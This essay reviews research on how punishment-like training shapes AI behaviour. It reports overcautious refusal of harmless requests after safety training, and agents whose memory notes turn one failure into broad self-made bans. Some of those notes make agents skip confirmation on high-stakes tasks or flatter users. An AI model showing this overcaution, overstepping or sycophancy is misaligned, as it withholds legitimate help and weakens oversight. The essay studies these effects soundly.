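Supporters of using animal learning as evidence about AI sometimes compare it with flight. The same aerodynamics keeps birds and aeroplanes up, even though aeroplanes don't flap their wings. The comparison is fair as long as we know which principle applies to both animals and AI. A finding about rats should carry over to an AI system if it follows from the evidence a learner gets, since the AI can get the same evidence. We have much less reason to expect it in a language model if it follows from how a rat's brain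 works.

Karpathy doubts that people and AI models learn by the same principles. He told Patel that in reinforcement learning, a model makes hundreds of attempts at a problem, and training then strengthens every token of the attempts that reached the right answer, including the wrong turns. He called this "sucking supervision through a straw" and said that a human would never do it, because people review their work and decide which parts went well. In his view, people use reinforcement learning mostly for physical skills, such as throwing a ball through a hoop, and hardly at all for solving problems.

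Karpathy also thinks that animals, unlike language models, are born with abilities that evolution gave them. A zebra can run a few minutes after birth without having learned to by trial and error. He sees pretraining as a practical substitute for this in language models, and calls it "crappy evolution". Patel objected that evolution provides a way of learning, whereas pretraining provides knowledge. Karpathy replied that pretraining provides both, since models also pick up general methods of learning from the patterns in text.

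These differences undermine some of the animal findings more than others, and parallel attempts matter a great deal. A rat that falls ill after eating a new food can't find out whether it would have fallen ill anyway, but GRPO always compares several attempts at the same task. If some of those attempts leave out an act that made no difference, an AI system should be less likely than a rat to learn to avoid that act.

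A language model has no evolved link between taste and illness, but it does learn associations in pretraining. Because these come from human writing, its mistakes should resemble those of a person reading about the job more than those of a rat.

The lack of pain matters most for experiments such as Kamin's and Estes's, in which shocks seemed to make rats afraid in general. We have no good reason to expect a low score to have the same effect. A penalty could still affect a wide range of a language model's behaviour, because all of it depends on the same weights, but that would be a different mechanism, and we could learn nothing about it from the strength of a shock.

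### Which predictions need a delay gradient

Only the view that learners blame whatever came closest in time to the punishment depends on a delay gradient for its main prediction. An agent trained with GRPO should become no warier of its last step than of its first, so that prediction should fail there. It should hold where developers use a temporal-difference formula with γλ below 1 and the forecasts are poor. Discounting could still produce a gradient in a learner that knew the cause of the punishment, as it may have done in Liley and colleagues' rats. But Manvi and colleagues set γ to 1, so a late penalty counts in full.

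The view that prior expectations decide what a model learns from punishment does not depend on a gradient. Even when the model gets only a score, its expectations can influence which alternatives become more likely as a punished act becomes less likely, and which other tasks it treats as similar.

The view that learners look back and compare rates only partly fits GRPO. GRPO does something close to comparing outcomes with and without an act, which requires no sense of time. But the prediction that rare penalties teach more depends on the intervals between penalties, and GRPO has no record of how long ago the last one came.

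The pessimistic view about rare punishment doesn't depend on a gradient either. Its prediction is most plausible when a common act is seldom penalised, as with the agent that deleted recklessly in half of its jobs. The prediction is less plausible at scale, because a developer who runs 100,000 attempts and penalises one in fifty gives the model 2,000 penalties to learn from.

Mistaken avoidance can last without any gradient when nothing tests it, and GRPO could make it very persistent. Suppose an agent has learned to refuse to compress logs 99% of the time, and that refusing scores 0 while compressing them would score 1. If one copy in a group of eight compresses the logs, it gets an advantage of 0.875 and the avoidance starts to fade. But the chance that any of the eight will try is only about 8%. In the other 92% of groups, every copy refuses and gets the same score, so training doesn't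 change the refusal.

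## Whether safety training attaches refusal to harmless features of requests

If a developer trains a model to refuse to explain how to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents, the model could learn not to help with theft, but it could also learn to refuse questions about filing cabinets. Refusing those questions would be a spurious safety heuristic stored in the model's weights, where it is much harder to find than in a written note.

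### Harmful requests with the harm removed

Xue and colleagues looked for such lessons in March 2026. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrite the harmful requests in a safety training dataset, removing whatever made each one harmful and keeping the rest. The filing cabinet request became a question about how to get documents out of the cabinet "legally and securely". If GPT-4o refused to answer a rewritten request, it had to rewrite it again.

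Xue and colleagues call these harmless remainders refusal triggers. GPT-4o also rewrote each trigger in three versions at different distances from the original. The most distant version could drop any detail, so it omitted the filing cabinet and kept only a question about safely obtaining documents from an office.

They then fine-tuned an "uncensored" version of Meta's Llama 3, which at first refused very little, and measured how often it refused the remainders:

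| Harmless request | Before training | Trained on refusals alone | Harmless examples mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original with the harm removed | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Same details, new wording | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| One detail dropped | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Any details dropped | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

The last column is better evidence than the 100% figure, because a model that sees only refusals during training can do perfectly by refusing everything, without connecting refusal to any feature of the request. The model in the last column had also trained on harmless requests with helpful answers, which accounted for 80% of its training objective. It still refused most of the remainders, and it refused fewer of them as they lost the details of the original.

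The same thing happened with Llama 2, an older model, but the evidence is weaker. Before this training, Llama 2 already refused 22% of the remainders but only 3% of the most distant versions, so some of the remainders may still have sounded suspicious.

Few people would consider a filing cabinet dangerous, so the result is evidence against the view that prior expectations determine what a model avoids, at least when the model learns by copying refusals.

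### Matched harmless examples

If a model refuses harmless requests because it has seen their wording only alongside refusals, it should help to show it the same wording with helpful answers. Xue and colleagues did this by using the remainders themselves as harmless training examples. They had 248 of them, and compared them with about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers:

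| | Before training | 22,000 generic examples | 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems refused | 0% | 95.75% | 0.99% |
| Database questions refused | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| Ordinary user questions refused | 5% | 57.22% | 21.11% |
| Harmless requests that look harmful, refused | 16.83% | 99.85% | 59.21% |
| Harmful requests answered | 85.71% | 1.36% | 7.95% |

The matched examples worked far better, although there were about ninety times fewer of them. But they made the model slightly less safe: it answered about 8% of one set of harmful requests instead of 1%, and 2% to 3% of two other sets instead of none.

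The result for maths is strange because school maths problems have little in common with burglary. Xue and colleagues point out that database commands contain words such as "inject" and "drop", which sound dangerous in other contexts, but this doesn't explain why the model refused to do arithmetic. Perhaps it had learned to help with requests that resembled Alpaca's and to refuse everything else. Harmful requests differ from Alpaca's in topic, style and many other ways, and the model could have used any of these differences to decide when to refuse. It would have fewer differences to use between a harmful request and its matched remainder, which differ mainly in the harm.

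When Xue and colleagues made the matched examples from the more distant rewrites, refusals of ordinary user questions rose from 21% to 55–60%. This agrees with the earlier calculation about chance features, in which a harmless case rules out only the features it contains.

Psychologists use a similar method, called discrimination training, to narrow an animal's fear. One signal comes before a shock, a similar signal never does, and the animal gradually learns to fear only the first. Safe days seem to have worked the same way for Larsen and Hyde's rats, keeping them from avoiding a harmless taste.

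Animals don't always learn from the contrast between punished and safe actions, though. Most of the rats studied by Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel and colleagues failed to single out the punished lever, despite also having a safe one. A model in fine-tuning has an easier task, because every training example comes with the right response.

### How refusal spreads between similar requests

A model uses the same weights for every request, so training it to refuse one request changes how it responds to others. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, describe the effect of training on a harmful prompt A on some other prompt B:

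change in the chance of refusing B ∝ similarity between A and B

Two prompts are similar here to the extent that adjusting the model's weights for one also changes its answer to the other. They can be similar in this sense even if a person would see at once that only one is harmful.

Lu and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. As training continued, the models refused more harmful requests and also more harmless ones that sounded harmful. The two larger models ended up refusing over 90% of the harmful requests, but also over 20% of these harmless ones.

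Lu and colleagues tracked the smallest model's probability of refusing three prompts: one about "terminating people I don't like", one about eliminating jobs at a company, and one about how a hurricane forms. Even for the hurricane question, the probability reached about 10% in the early and middle stages of training. One question about the weather is weak evidence, but it suggests that refusal can spread to requests very unlike the harmful ones before a model visibly refuses anything harmless.

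The similarity between harmful prompts and their harmless lookalikes stayed high throughout ordinary fine-tuning. Lu and colleagues therefore added a stage before safety training that taught the model to represent the two kinds of prompt differently in its middle layers. Afterwards, the model refused fewer harmless prompts and was still about as safe. The harmless prompts for this stage came from XSTest, which was also one of the five tests of over-refusal, so the other four tests are more convincing.

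The wording of the refusal matters too. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, divided refusals into a statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and a rationale, which explains what is wrong with the request. They fine-tuned models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 responses to harmful requests. Llama 3.1 then answered this share of the harmless lookalikes in XSTest:

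- 39% after training on a statement followed by a rationale
- 48% after training on the statement alone
- 71% after training on the rationale alone
- 80% when the rationale also named the action the user had asked about

In all four cases, it complied with only 2% to 6% of harmful requests.

A standard apology fits any harmful request, so a model can learn to produce it in response to a single word. To test this, Kim and Kim trained five versions of the model on rationales, adding the apology only when the request contained the word assigned to that version. The version assigned "shoot" answered 72% of harmless questions about shooting, such as shooting photographs, while the other four answered 88% to 90%. The difference for "money" was smaller, at 36% against 42%, or three questions out of 50.

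Part of the problem may be that the responses all begin with the same words, whatever those words mean. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every rationale, the model answered 44% of the harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, compared with 71% without the phrase.

The advantage of a specific rationale resembles the result of the pirate game, where many players changed their behaviour after reading which planet attracted the pirates. In both cases, learning improved when the learner had information about why something was bad. The comparison is loose, since the players read an explanation while the models learned to write one.

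### False cues in tool use

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Spurious Tool Use* that reinforcement learning can also attach behaviour to an irrelevant feature. They used GRPO to train a small language model on 500 factual questions, which usually call for a web search, and 500 maths problems, which call for a programming tool. In each experiment they added a meaningless cue to either all the factual questions or all the maths problems. One cue for the factual questions was a tag that looked like a reference number from a web index. The reward depended only on the final answer.

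After training, the researchers put the same tag on maths problems. The model searched the web on 40.1% of school maths problems with the tag and on 0.9% of the same problems without it. An unnecessary search often doesn't harm the answer, so a developer who checked only the answers could easily miss this behaviour.

Yang and colleagues then tested another cue, an instruction about the format of the answer, and varied the share of questions with the cue that were factual. When all of them were factual, the cue increased searching on a set of harder maths problems by 21.7 percentage points. The increase was about 12 points when 80% or 90% were factual, and at most about 2 points when 70% or fewer were.

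This could explain why a few matched examples have such a large effect. If filing cabinets appear in one harmful request and nowhere else in the training data, they appear with refusal 100% of the time. A single matched harmless example reduces this to 50%, well below the level at which the model stopped learning the false cue. But Yang and colleagues tested these percentages with one cue and one training run each, so the threshold could be quite different elsewhere.

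To have much effect, a false cue also had to suit the tool. Adding tags that looked like computer code to the factual questions increased unnecessary web searches by at most 3.5 points, which resembles selective association in rats. The model had to be learning to use the tool well, too. It improved greatly on the factual questions but hardly at all on the maths, and no cue made it use the programming tool unnecessarily.

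When Yang and colleagues subtracted half a point for each tool call that a second model judged unnecessary, the false searches almost disappeared. This is punishment in the psychologist's sense, applied to the specific act at fault, and it didn't make the model worse at maths. But their main results for the penalised models are on maths problems, where searching is never needed, so they don't show whether the models also became reluctant to search when they should.

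Penalizing one thing doesn't prevent a system from learning false cues about another. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) had a program learn from comparisons what counts as success in a simple game. The player carried a glass of water to a goal, and in one version lost a point for standing on lava. Because the water became still when the player stopped at the goal, the program sometimes learned to count still water itself as success, even in the version with lava.

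### The goblins

OpenAI accidentally rewarded ChatGPT for mentioning goblins, and the habit spread. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), mentions of goblins in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the mentions to a reward for the "Nerdy" personality, a style users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward scored answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than other answers to the same problem.

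The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so Nerdy responses averaged about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other responses. During training, OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet mentions increased by nearly the same proportion without those instructions as with them.

OpenAI suspects a feedback loop in which the reward made goblins more common in the model's answers, some of those answers became examples for later fine-tuning, and the next model learned the habit by copying them. The company removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but it had already started training GPT-5.5, so it had to add an instruction to its coding product that discouraged mentions of goblins.

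Refusals could spread in the same way if developers reuse a model's needless refusals as training examples. Subtler avoidance would be harder to catch. For example, if OpenAI had accidentally penalised mentions of goblins, they might have become rarer everywhere, and probably no one would have complained.

### Imitation and punishment

The main objection to treating over-refusal as evidence about punishment is that most of these models were only trained to imitate refusals and were never punished for their own responses. The fine-tuning studies therefore show how refusal generalises, but not which features of a request a model learns to avoid after its own response is punished.

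Xue and colleagues' experiment with reinforcement learning partly answers this. The same Llama 3 model wrote its own responses to harmful requests, and a rule scored them according to whether they were harmful. Training also discouraged the model from moving too far from its original behaviour. The results were very different from those of fine-tuning:

| | Before training | Reinforcement learning, generic examples | Reinforcement learning, matched examples |
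|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems refused | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Database questions refused | 0.8% | 2.1% | 1.3% |
| Ordinary user questions refused | 5% | 6.67% | 4.44% |
| Harmless requests that look harmful, refused | 16.83% | 98.48% | 57.09% |
| Harmful requests answered | 85.71% | 8.22% | 25.33% |

Refusal no longer spread to maths problems, but it still spread to nearly all the harmless requests that looked harmful. The model never refused maths problems at the start, so reinforcement learning would have had almost no refusals of them to strengthen. It did already refuse some of the harmless requests that looked harmful.

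So punishment can produce needless caution, but the caution seems to stay closer to what the model did wrong. Matched examples again reduced needless caution, but they weakened refusal of harmful requests more than they did in fine-tuning. In one test, the model trained with matched examples answered a quarter of the harmful requests, compared with 8% after training with generic examples.

The experiment used only one model, and Xue and colleagues counted refusals by looking for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which can be misleading. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, found that a similar method put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, while two other models that read the full responses put it at 20.9%. GPT-5 mini often began with a refusal and then answered anyway. Such errors could change the figures, but probably couldn't explain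 a rise from 17% to 98%.

A more important limitation is that the rule scored every response as soon as the model finished it, so this experiment can't show whether sparse or delayed punishment makes needless caution more likely.

### How often current models refuse harmless requests

The most capable models refuse much less often than these small experimental ones. In August 2026 Jordan tested six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 7,664 prompts from public tests. The models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, an older test. Xue and colleagues' trained models had refused more than half of the prompts in a harder test. On that test, Anthropic's Opus 5 refused the least, at 6.2%, and its smaller Haiku 4.5 refused the most, at 32.8%. On FalseReject, a newer test, the six models refused between 15.2% and 45.2% of the prompts.

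Developers' own tests can give much lower figures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the model refused 0% of harmless requests about sensitive subjects, or 0.34% with the instructions the company uses on its own website. The corresponding rates for Opus 5 were 0.09% and 0.47%, far below Jordan's 6.2% for the same model. This gap suggests that over-refusal depends heavily on how closely the test prompts resemble harmful ones.

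Refusals are also uncommon in ordinary use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports refusal rates of 2.3% to 4.3% for three open-weight models on 100,000 prompts from real users. Some of those prompts may have deserved a refusal. In *HealMed* (2026), a medical test in nine languages, GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of questions and Gemini 3 Flash refused none.

Users can meet more refusals than these figures suggest, because some developers run separate programs, called classifiers, that block requests. Anthropic measured its low rates with these extra safeguards turned off. About half of Opus 5's refusals in Jordan's tests came from a classifier. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing company Vals AI saw refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions when it tested Claude Fable 5. A classifier may have spurious rules of its own,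 but the model itself did not learn them.

Jordan's results also suggest that current models respond to more than alarming words. In 265 cases where a model sometimes refused a request for something usable, such as instructions or code, Jordan asked it to explain the same topic instead. The model answered every time in 263 of those cases. If the topic alone had triggered the refusals, the models should have refused many of the requests for explanations too.

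Still, stricter training can make a model refuse more harmless requests. Anthropic found that, in its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. The low rates of such refusals elsewhere show that a model can be cautious without refusing most harmless requests, but they don't show whether developers achieved this with matched examples, better grading or more capable models.

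### Separating rare penalties from missing contrast

None of these studies varied how often harmful answers were penalized. To test whether the rarity of penalties matters, developers could train four groups of models by reinforcement learning. They would penalize every harmful answer in two groups but only one in fifty in the other two, where the rest would score the same as a harmless answer. In each pair, one group would also train on 250 matched harmless requests and the other on 250 generic harmless requests.

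All four groups of models should receive the same number of penalties, unlike the people in the pirate game. If each group received 1,000, the models with rare penalties would have to give 50,000 harmful answers in training, compared with 1,000 for models penalised every time. The researchers could then test every model on harmful requests, maths problems, and stripped versions of harmful requests that they had kept out of the matched examples.

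If needless caution comes mainly from a lack of contrast, the models trained without matched examples should refuse more of the stripped requests, however rare the penalties were. If the rarity of penalties causes the caution, the models trained with rare penalties should refuse more of the stripped requests even when they had matched examples. On the pessimistic view, rare penalties teach very little, so the models trained with them should keep answering harmful requests as well as harmless ones.

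Another group of models would learn to refuse without penalties, by copying the refusals that the punished models had written. This would separate the effects of punishment from those of imitation. Both groups would have learned the same refusals, so if only the imitating models refused maths problems, the difference would come from how they had learned to refuse.

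## Whether agents that keep notes turn single failures into lasting prohibitions

An agent that keeps notes can learn a new rule from one failure. Training usually changes a model's weights a little at a time, but a note such as "never delete folders" can take full effect in the next job. This makes agent memory the closest counterpart in AI to a taste aversion formed after a single illness. Researchers can also read the notes to see what the agent recorded as the cause of the failure.

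### One failed fusion

*Learn2Play Bench* consists of 20 text games whose rules agents have to discover by playing. In one of them, GemForge, players make gems from raw ingredients and then fuse gems into more valuable ones. A pair that matches no recipe turns to slag.

Claude Opus 5 played five rounds of GemForge with EvoTest, a method that rewrites an agent's instructions based on earlier rounds. The agent tried one fusion, jade with opal, and got slag. By the fifth round, its instructions prohibited all fusions at the second and third tiers, including combinations it had not tried, one of which would have worked. The agent scored 46, 81, 83, 83 and 83 points out of a possible 791.

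The ban can't explain why the score stopped at 83, because the agent had reached 83 two rounds before the ban appeared in its instructions. At most, the ban prevented later improvement. The researchers warn that this one case doesn't explain the average results. With another model, Kimi K3, EvoTest reached about 82% of the best possible score in this game on average. Opus 5 itself reached 94% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which kept the earlier rounds in its session.

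The ban was still a poor inference. GemForge has four recipes for fusing the simplest gems. If there are five such gems, six of the ten possible pairs fail, so one failure is very weak evidence about the other pairs. The ban was also broader than most taste aversions. Children who turned against Mapletoff still ate other ice cream, but this agent gave up two whole classes of fusion. An agent that obeys such a rule never makes the fusion that would disprove it, so the rule can last, as avoidance does in the hot stove effect.

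A prohibition based on one failure can also be right. In another run, Opus 5 wrote "never combine tier-3 gems" after a failed fusion. The game's recipes stop at the third tier, so the rule may well have been correct. But the agent also assumed it had found all the other recipes, and it kept repeating a plan worth 426 points.

The best human players changed their approach more often than the agents did. In games that stayed the same from round to round, the similarity between actions in consecutive rounds, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.54 for the top three players and 0.66 for agents running Opus 5. After a drop in score, the players set a new personal best in the next round in 13 of 39 cases, and the agents did so in 52 of 238. These figures cover only the most successful players and can't show why they did better.

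### Raw records and written lessons

Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* that every lesson an agent writes is partly a guess, because the agent usually knows only whether the whole job succeeded. The record of the job often contains evidence that would expose a bad guess, but most memory systems give the agent only the lesson.

Keeping complete records instead avoids the guess, at the cost of much more reading. *Learn2Play Bench* compared the two approaches. This table shows the best score that each agent reached, as a percentage of a reference score for each game, averaged over all 20 games:

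| What the agent kept from earlier rounds | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete records | 63.3 | 60.9 | 48.7 |
| Rewritten instructions (EvoTest) | 62.4 | 66.1 | 47.5 |
| Lessons about each round (Reflexion) | 61.6 | 64.8 | 53.5 |
| Reasoning lessons (ReasoningBank) | 59.9 | 60.2 | 51.9 |
| Procedures from successful rounds only (AWM) | 56.1 | 50.7 | 47.0 |
| Nothing | 54.7 | 53.4 | 48.7 |

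Complete records led with Kimi K3, but only by about a point, and two kinds of written lesson outperformed them with Opus 5. These results don't support a general preference for complete records. They do suggest that developers shouldn't try to prevent false prohibitions by leaving failures out of an agent's memory. AWM, the only method that ignored failures, came last or second to last with every model.

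Lee and colleagues tried to get the advantages of both with WikiTrace, a system in which each lesson links to a summary and the complete record of the job it came from. The agent starts with the lessons and follows the links when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another or comes from a failed job. It can then start from the outcome and look back over what happened, much as Gallistel thinks animals do.

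On eight sets of tasks, agents averaged 79.5 points without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with both lessons and links. Lee and colleagues also measured how often an agent with memory failed a task that it usually solved without it. This happened 6.5% of the time with the lessons alone and 4.5% with both. Agents run again without memory failed these tasks 9.7% of the time, because their behavior varies between attempts. So in this study, even unchecked lessons did more good than harm.

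Lee and colleagues collected 355 failures from five memory systems on tasks that the agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. A language model compared each failure with a successful attempt and traced 52% of them to a lesson the agent had followed. The most common problem was that the lesson was wrong. For example, one rule for a household game was that a task ended once an object was next to a lit lamp, although the record it was based on contradicted this.

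An agent's lessons can also get worse as it revises them. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 19 puzzles that it could solve without memory. The model revised its lessons after each puzzle, with access to the correct solutions. After ten rounds, it solved only about 53% of the same puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from all the puzzles at once, it still solved all of them.

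The model had no failures to learn from in that experiment, so punishment can't have caused the damage. Zhang and colleagues found that revision tends to remove the conditions under which a lesson applies. Over many revisions, "don't delete another team's folder unless there is a backup" could similarly shrink to "don't delete folders", leaving the agent with a broad prohibition even though its original lesson was sound.

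More capable models also have this problem. Zhang and colleagues let coding agents manage their own memory over 400 steps of a similar puzzle task. GPT-5.5 solved 78% of the test puzzles without memory. With memory, it peaked at 80% and ended at 68%. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% without memory to 58%, then fell to 48%, still above its score without memory.

### How a deleted rule can return

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a way in which a rule could come back after someone deletes it, which they call error reproduction. On the server, it might happen like this:

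1. The agent deletes the invoices, gets a penalty and writes "never delete folders".
2. In its next fifty clean-up jobs, it obeys the rule and frees space by compressing files. All fifty jobs go well.
3. A developer decides that the rule is too broad and deletes it, but keeps the records of the jobs.
4. The agent reads the records to write new lessons. The only job with a deletion went badly, and the fifty without one went well, so it writes "never delete folders" again.

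The records are accurate, but the rule affected what the agent did and therefore what it recorded. Across these 51 jobs, ΔP for deleting a folder is 1, the highest possible value, even though the agent has deleted only one folder. The fifty jobs in which the agent obeyed the rule seem to support it, but they could not have shown that deleting a folder is sometimes safe.

Wang and colleagues propose that agents keep their records but not their conclusions. Before each job, the agent can write guidance from the relevant records, and it discards this guidance afterwards. They compared this with three other designs, using three open-weight models on household, shopping and science tasks. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks before its final test on new ones:

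| What the agent kept | New tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Records, with temporary guidance for each task | 59.9% |
| Records | 53.5% |
| Records and rules | 49.3% |
| Rules | 49.0% |

These designs differ in several ways, so Wang and colleagues also compared agents that wrote the same kind of guidance but either discarded or stored it. Discarding it worked better in all four comparisons, but the advantage varied widely. Llama-4-Scout solved 54.7% of household tasks when it discarded its guidance and 26.7% when it stored it. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, the figures were 96.0% and 92.7%.

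The evidence that bad rules lead to more bad rules is weaker. Wang and colleagues flagged a rule as suspect if agents succeeded less often on tasks where they had retrieved it. In most of the six settings they examined, new rules were more likely to be suspect if agents had written them from records made under the influence of suspect rules. But difficult tasks could produce the same pattern, since agents fail at them more often whatever rules they retrieve. Wang and colleagues say their analysis doesn't show that one bad rule causes the next.

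Temporary guidance wouldn't necessarily solve the problem on the server either. The agent would still have fifty successful jobs in which it deleted nothing and one disastrous job in which it deleted a folder, so it would probably advise against deleting folders when it wrote guidance for the next job. To break the cycle, something has to make the agent delete a folder that is safe to delete.

Incorrect rules don't always lower an agent's success rate much. Wang and colleagues gave one model 30 tasks in simulated apps, with correct rules, incorrect rules or none. It solved 40% with correct rules, 23% with none and 20% with incorrect rules, or about one task fewer than with none. Most of the rules in this research aren't prohibitions, so the success rates show the effects of storing rules in general.

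### Trying to refute a lesson before keeping it

The gem agent might have kept its ban out of its instructions if it had first tried a few more fusions. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, built a system that applies this idea to every lesson. They began by adding lessons to an agent's memory one at a time and testing the agent on four kinds of task:

- the task that had led to the lesson
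- similar tasks where the lesson should help
- tasks that looked similar but where the lesson didn't apply
- tasks the agent could already do

Many lessons helped with similar tasks but did harm where they didn't apply. Broad lessons did considerably more harm than specific ones, both on tasks that only looked similar and on tasks the agent could already do. Some harmful lessons became useful when Tang and colleagues narrowed the conditions for applying them.

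In the full system, the agent must write each lesson as a hypothesis that states when it applies, what the agent should do differently, what should improve and how to check the result. For example, the agent on the server might propose checking for a backup whenever a clean-up job involves another team's folder. The system then compares the agent's performance with and without the lesson on about 40 tasks, including 16 chosen to expose a lesson that is too broad. It accepts the lesson only if the lesson helps where it should, rarely fails when the system tries to refute it and does almost no damage to what the agent could already do. If a useful lesson fails only in certain situations, the system narrows it once and tests it again.

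The system accepted 104 of 380 proposed lessons. It rejected another 101 that had helped on similar tasks because they did too much harm elsewhere. Attempts to refute these rejected lessons succeeded about 23% of the time, compared with about 1% for the accepted lessons. An agent that judged lessons only by whether they helped with similar tasks would have kept those 101.

When Tang and colleagues removed the attempts at refutation, the share of harmful lessons among those accepted rose from 3.6% to 10.6%, and success on a set of web tasks fell from 39.8% to 37.4%. When a language model decided which lessons to accept, success was lower still, at 36.7%. The model's judgment of a rule like "never delete folders" might rest on the same expectations that made the rule seem sensible, whereas a test can reveal a task that fails because of the rule.

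This kind of test is well suited to countering the hot stove effect, because it creates the experiences that avoidance prevents. But it could also lead the system to reject sound rules about rare dangers. Suppose one reckless deletion in fifty destroys something important, and the system tries a rule against reckless deletion on eight ordinary jobs. There is an 85% chance (0.98⁸) that none of the eight would have gone wrong without the rule, in which case the rule would show no benefit and the system would reject it. Developers could avoid this by building test jobs that always contain the danger, but they would have to know what the danger was.

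### Notes that make agents less careful

Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, found that agents also write overly broad rules in notes about ordinary work, which suggests that punishment is not the reason they do so. The researchers had agents carry out minor chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me", and the agent then wrote a note for future sessions.

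Later, the agents worked on simulated tasks with much higher stakes, in which they could discover a good reason to check with the user before going ahead. These are the shares of coding tasks in which they acted without checking:

| Model | No memory | Full transcript of the chore | Agent's own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 33% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.4% | 11% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6% | 9% | 38% |
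| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1% | 14% | 15% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% | 2% | 5% |

The notes had much the same effect on everyday tasks outside coding. The agents' only penalty for asking too often was a mild one, a user's objection, and as a result they were not cautious enough. The models varied greatly, so neither the notes nor the transcripts made carelessness inevitable.

Another experiment by Liang and colleagues more closely resembles learning from a bad outcome. Users described setbacks caused by lax feedback, such as failing an exam after someone reassured them instead of correcting them. The agents made notes and later reviewed 40 sound arguments. Opus 4.7 claimed to find a flaw in about 1% of them without memory and in 60% with its notes. Sonnet 5 reached 64% with its notes.

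This resembles over-refusal because the agents became wary of harmless things after learning about a harm. But they had not given the bad feedback themselves, so they were not reacting to a failure of their own. The same method could also make them too generous. When users asked for kindness after a painful event, Sonnet 4.6's notes raised how often it preferred the user's poem over a better one from 21% to 55%.

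The agents overgeneralised both when they wrote notes and when they used them. A language model judged 93% of 599 notes to be broader than the user's instruction. However, narrower notes were hardly any safer, as agents acted without checking in 79% of cases with the narrower notes and 86% with the broadest. This seems to conflict with Tang and colleagues' finding that specific lessons do less harm. One possible explanation is that an agent can read "the user didn't want to confirm this deletion" and infer a general preference that isn't in the note. If so, developers can't identify dangerous notes by reading them, and need to test how agents behave with them.

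Agents also rely too much on what has worked before. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, gave six models a task with a calendar, a task list or an email program, then changed one detail of the program without announcing it. In some tests, they changed what a number meant, so that priority 1 went from highest to lowest, and the documentation did not explain the change. Agents with no experience of the program succeeded 63% of the time, but those that had succeeded once before the change succeeded only 23% of the time, because they repeated what had worked.

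Some of them did so even though they could see the new instructions. When the calendar's participant field was renamed from "attendees" to "guests", the agent could see the new name in the tool's description and still use the old one. Xu and colleagues found that telling agents about the update barely helped. Having them check the result afterwards worked, but it more than doubled the number of model calls.

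### Whether failures count for more than successes

Even if agents overgeneralise from both failures and successes, they might still learn more from one than from the other. Early evidence suggested that they learn more from successes. In *In-Context Learning Agents Are Asymmetric Belief Updaters*, Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024) gave language models simple choice tasks from psychology. The models learned more from outcomes that were better than expected than from outcomes that were worse. This pattern reversed for options they had not chosen and disappeared when the outcomes didn't depend on their choices.

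A learner like this would be slow to give up an option that had gone badly, which counts against single failures becoming lasting prohibitions. But once it had given up an option, it would pay more attention to bad news about that option than to good news. Showing it what would have happened if it had tried again otherwise works well against the hot stove effect, but might help less in this case.

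Later work partly fits the idea that failures count for less. The models that Horowitz and Plonsky tested in 2025 usually returned to a gamble soon after it had lost, and in the experiments by Xu and colleagues in 2026, one success was enough to make agents stop checking. But the notes about lax feedback affected agents' judgements very strongly. These studies used different models and tasks, and none compared a success with a failure of the same size, so we can't tell from them which counts for more. The 2024 models are also long out of date, and because they learned directly from a list of outcomes, they may not behave like an agent that turns each outcome into a rule.

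### The missing experiment

None of these studies kept the failure the same while varying how late the penalty came, how rare it was or how many plausible causes it had. We therefore can't tell whether delayed and sparse punishment makes agents write worse rules, or whether agents write overly broad rules about almost anything.

Developers could run such an experiment with the job on the server. In every version, the agent would delete the invoices and then read the same complaint, that last year's invoices were missing. The complaint would come immediately after the deletion in some versions, at the end of the job in others, and twenty jobs later in the rest. Every reckless deletion would lead to a complaint in some versions, and only one in fifty would in others. For some agents, the deletion would be the only unusual event, while others would also be working for the finance team and using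 a new tool for the first time.

The researchers would record the cause each agent gave for the failure in its note and how broad a rule it wrote. They would then count the harmless jobs each agent refused, both soon afterwards and a hundred jobs later.

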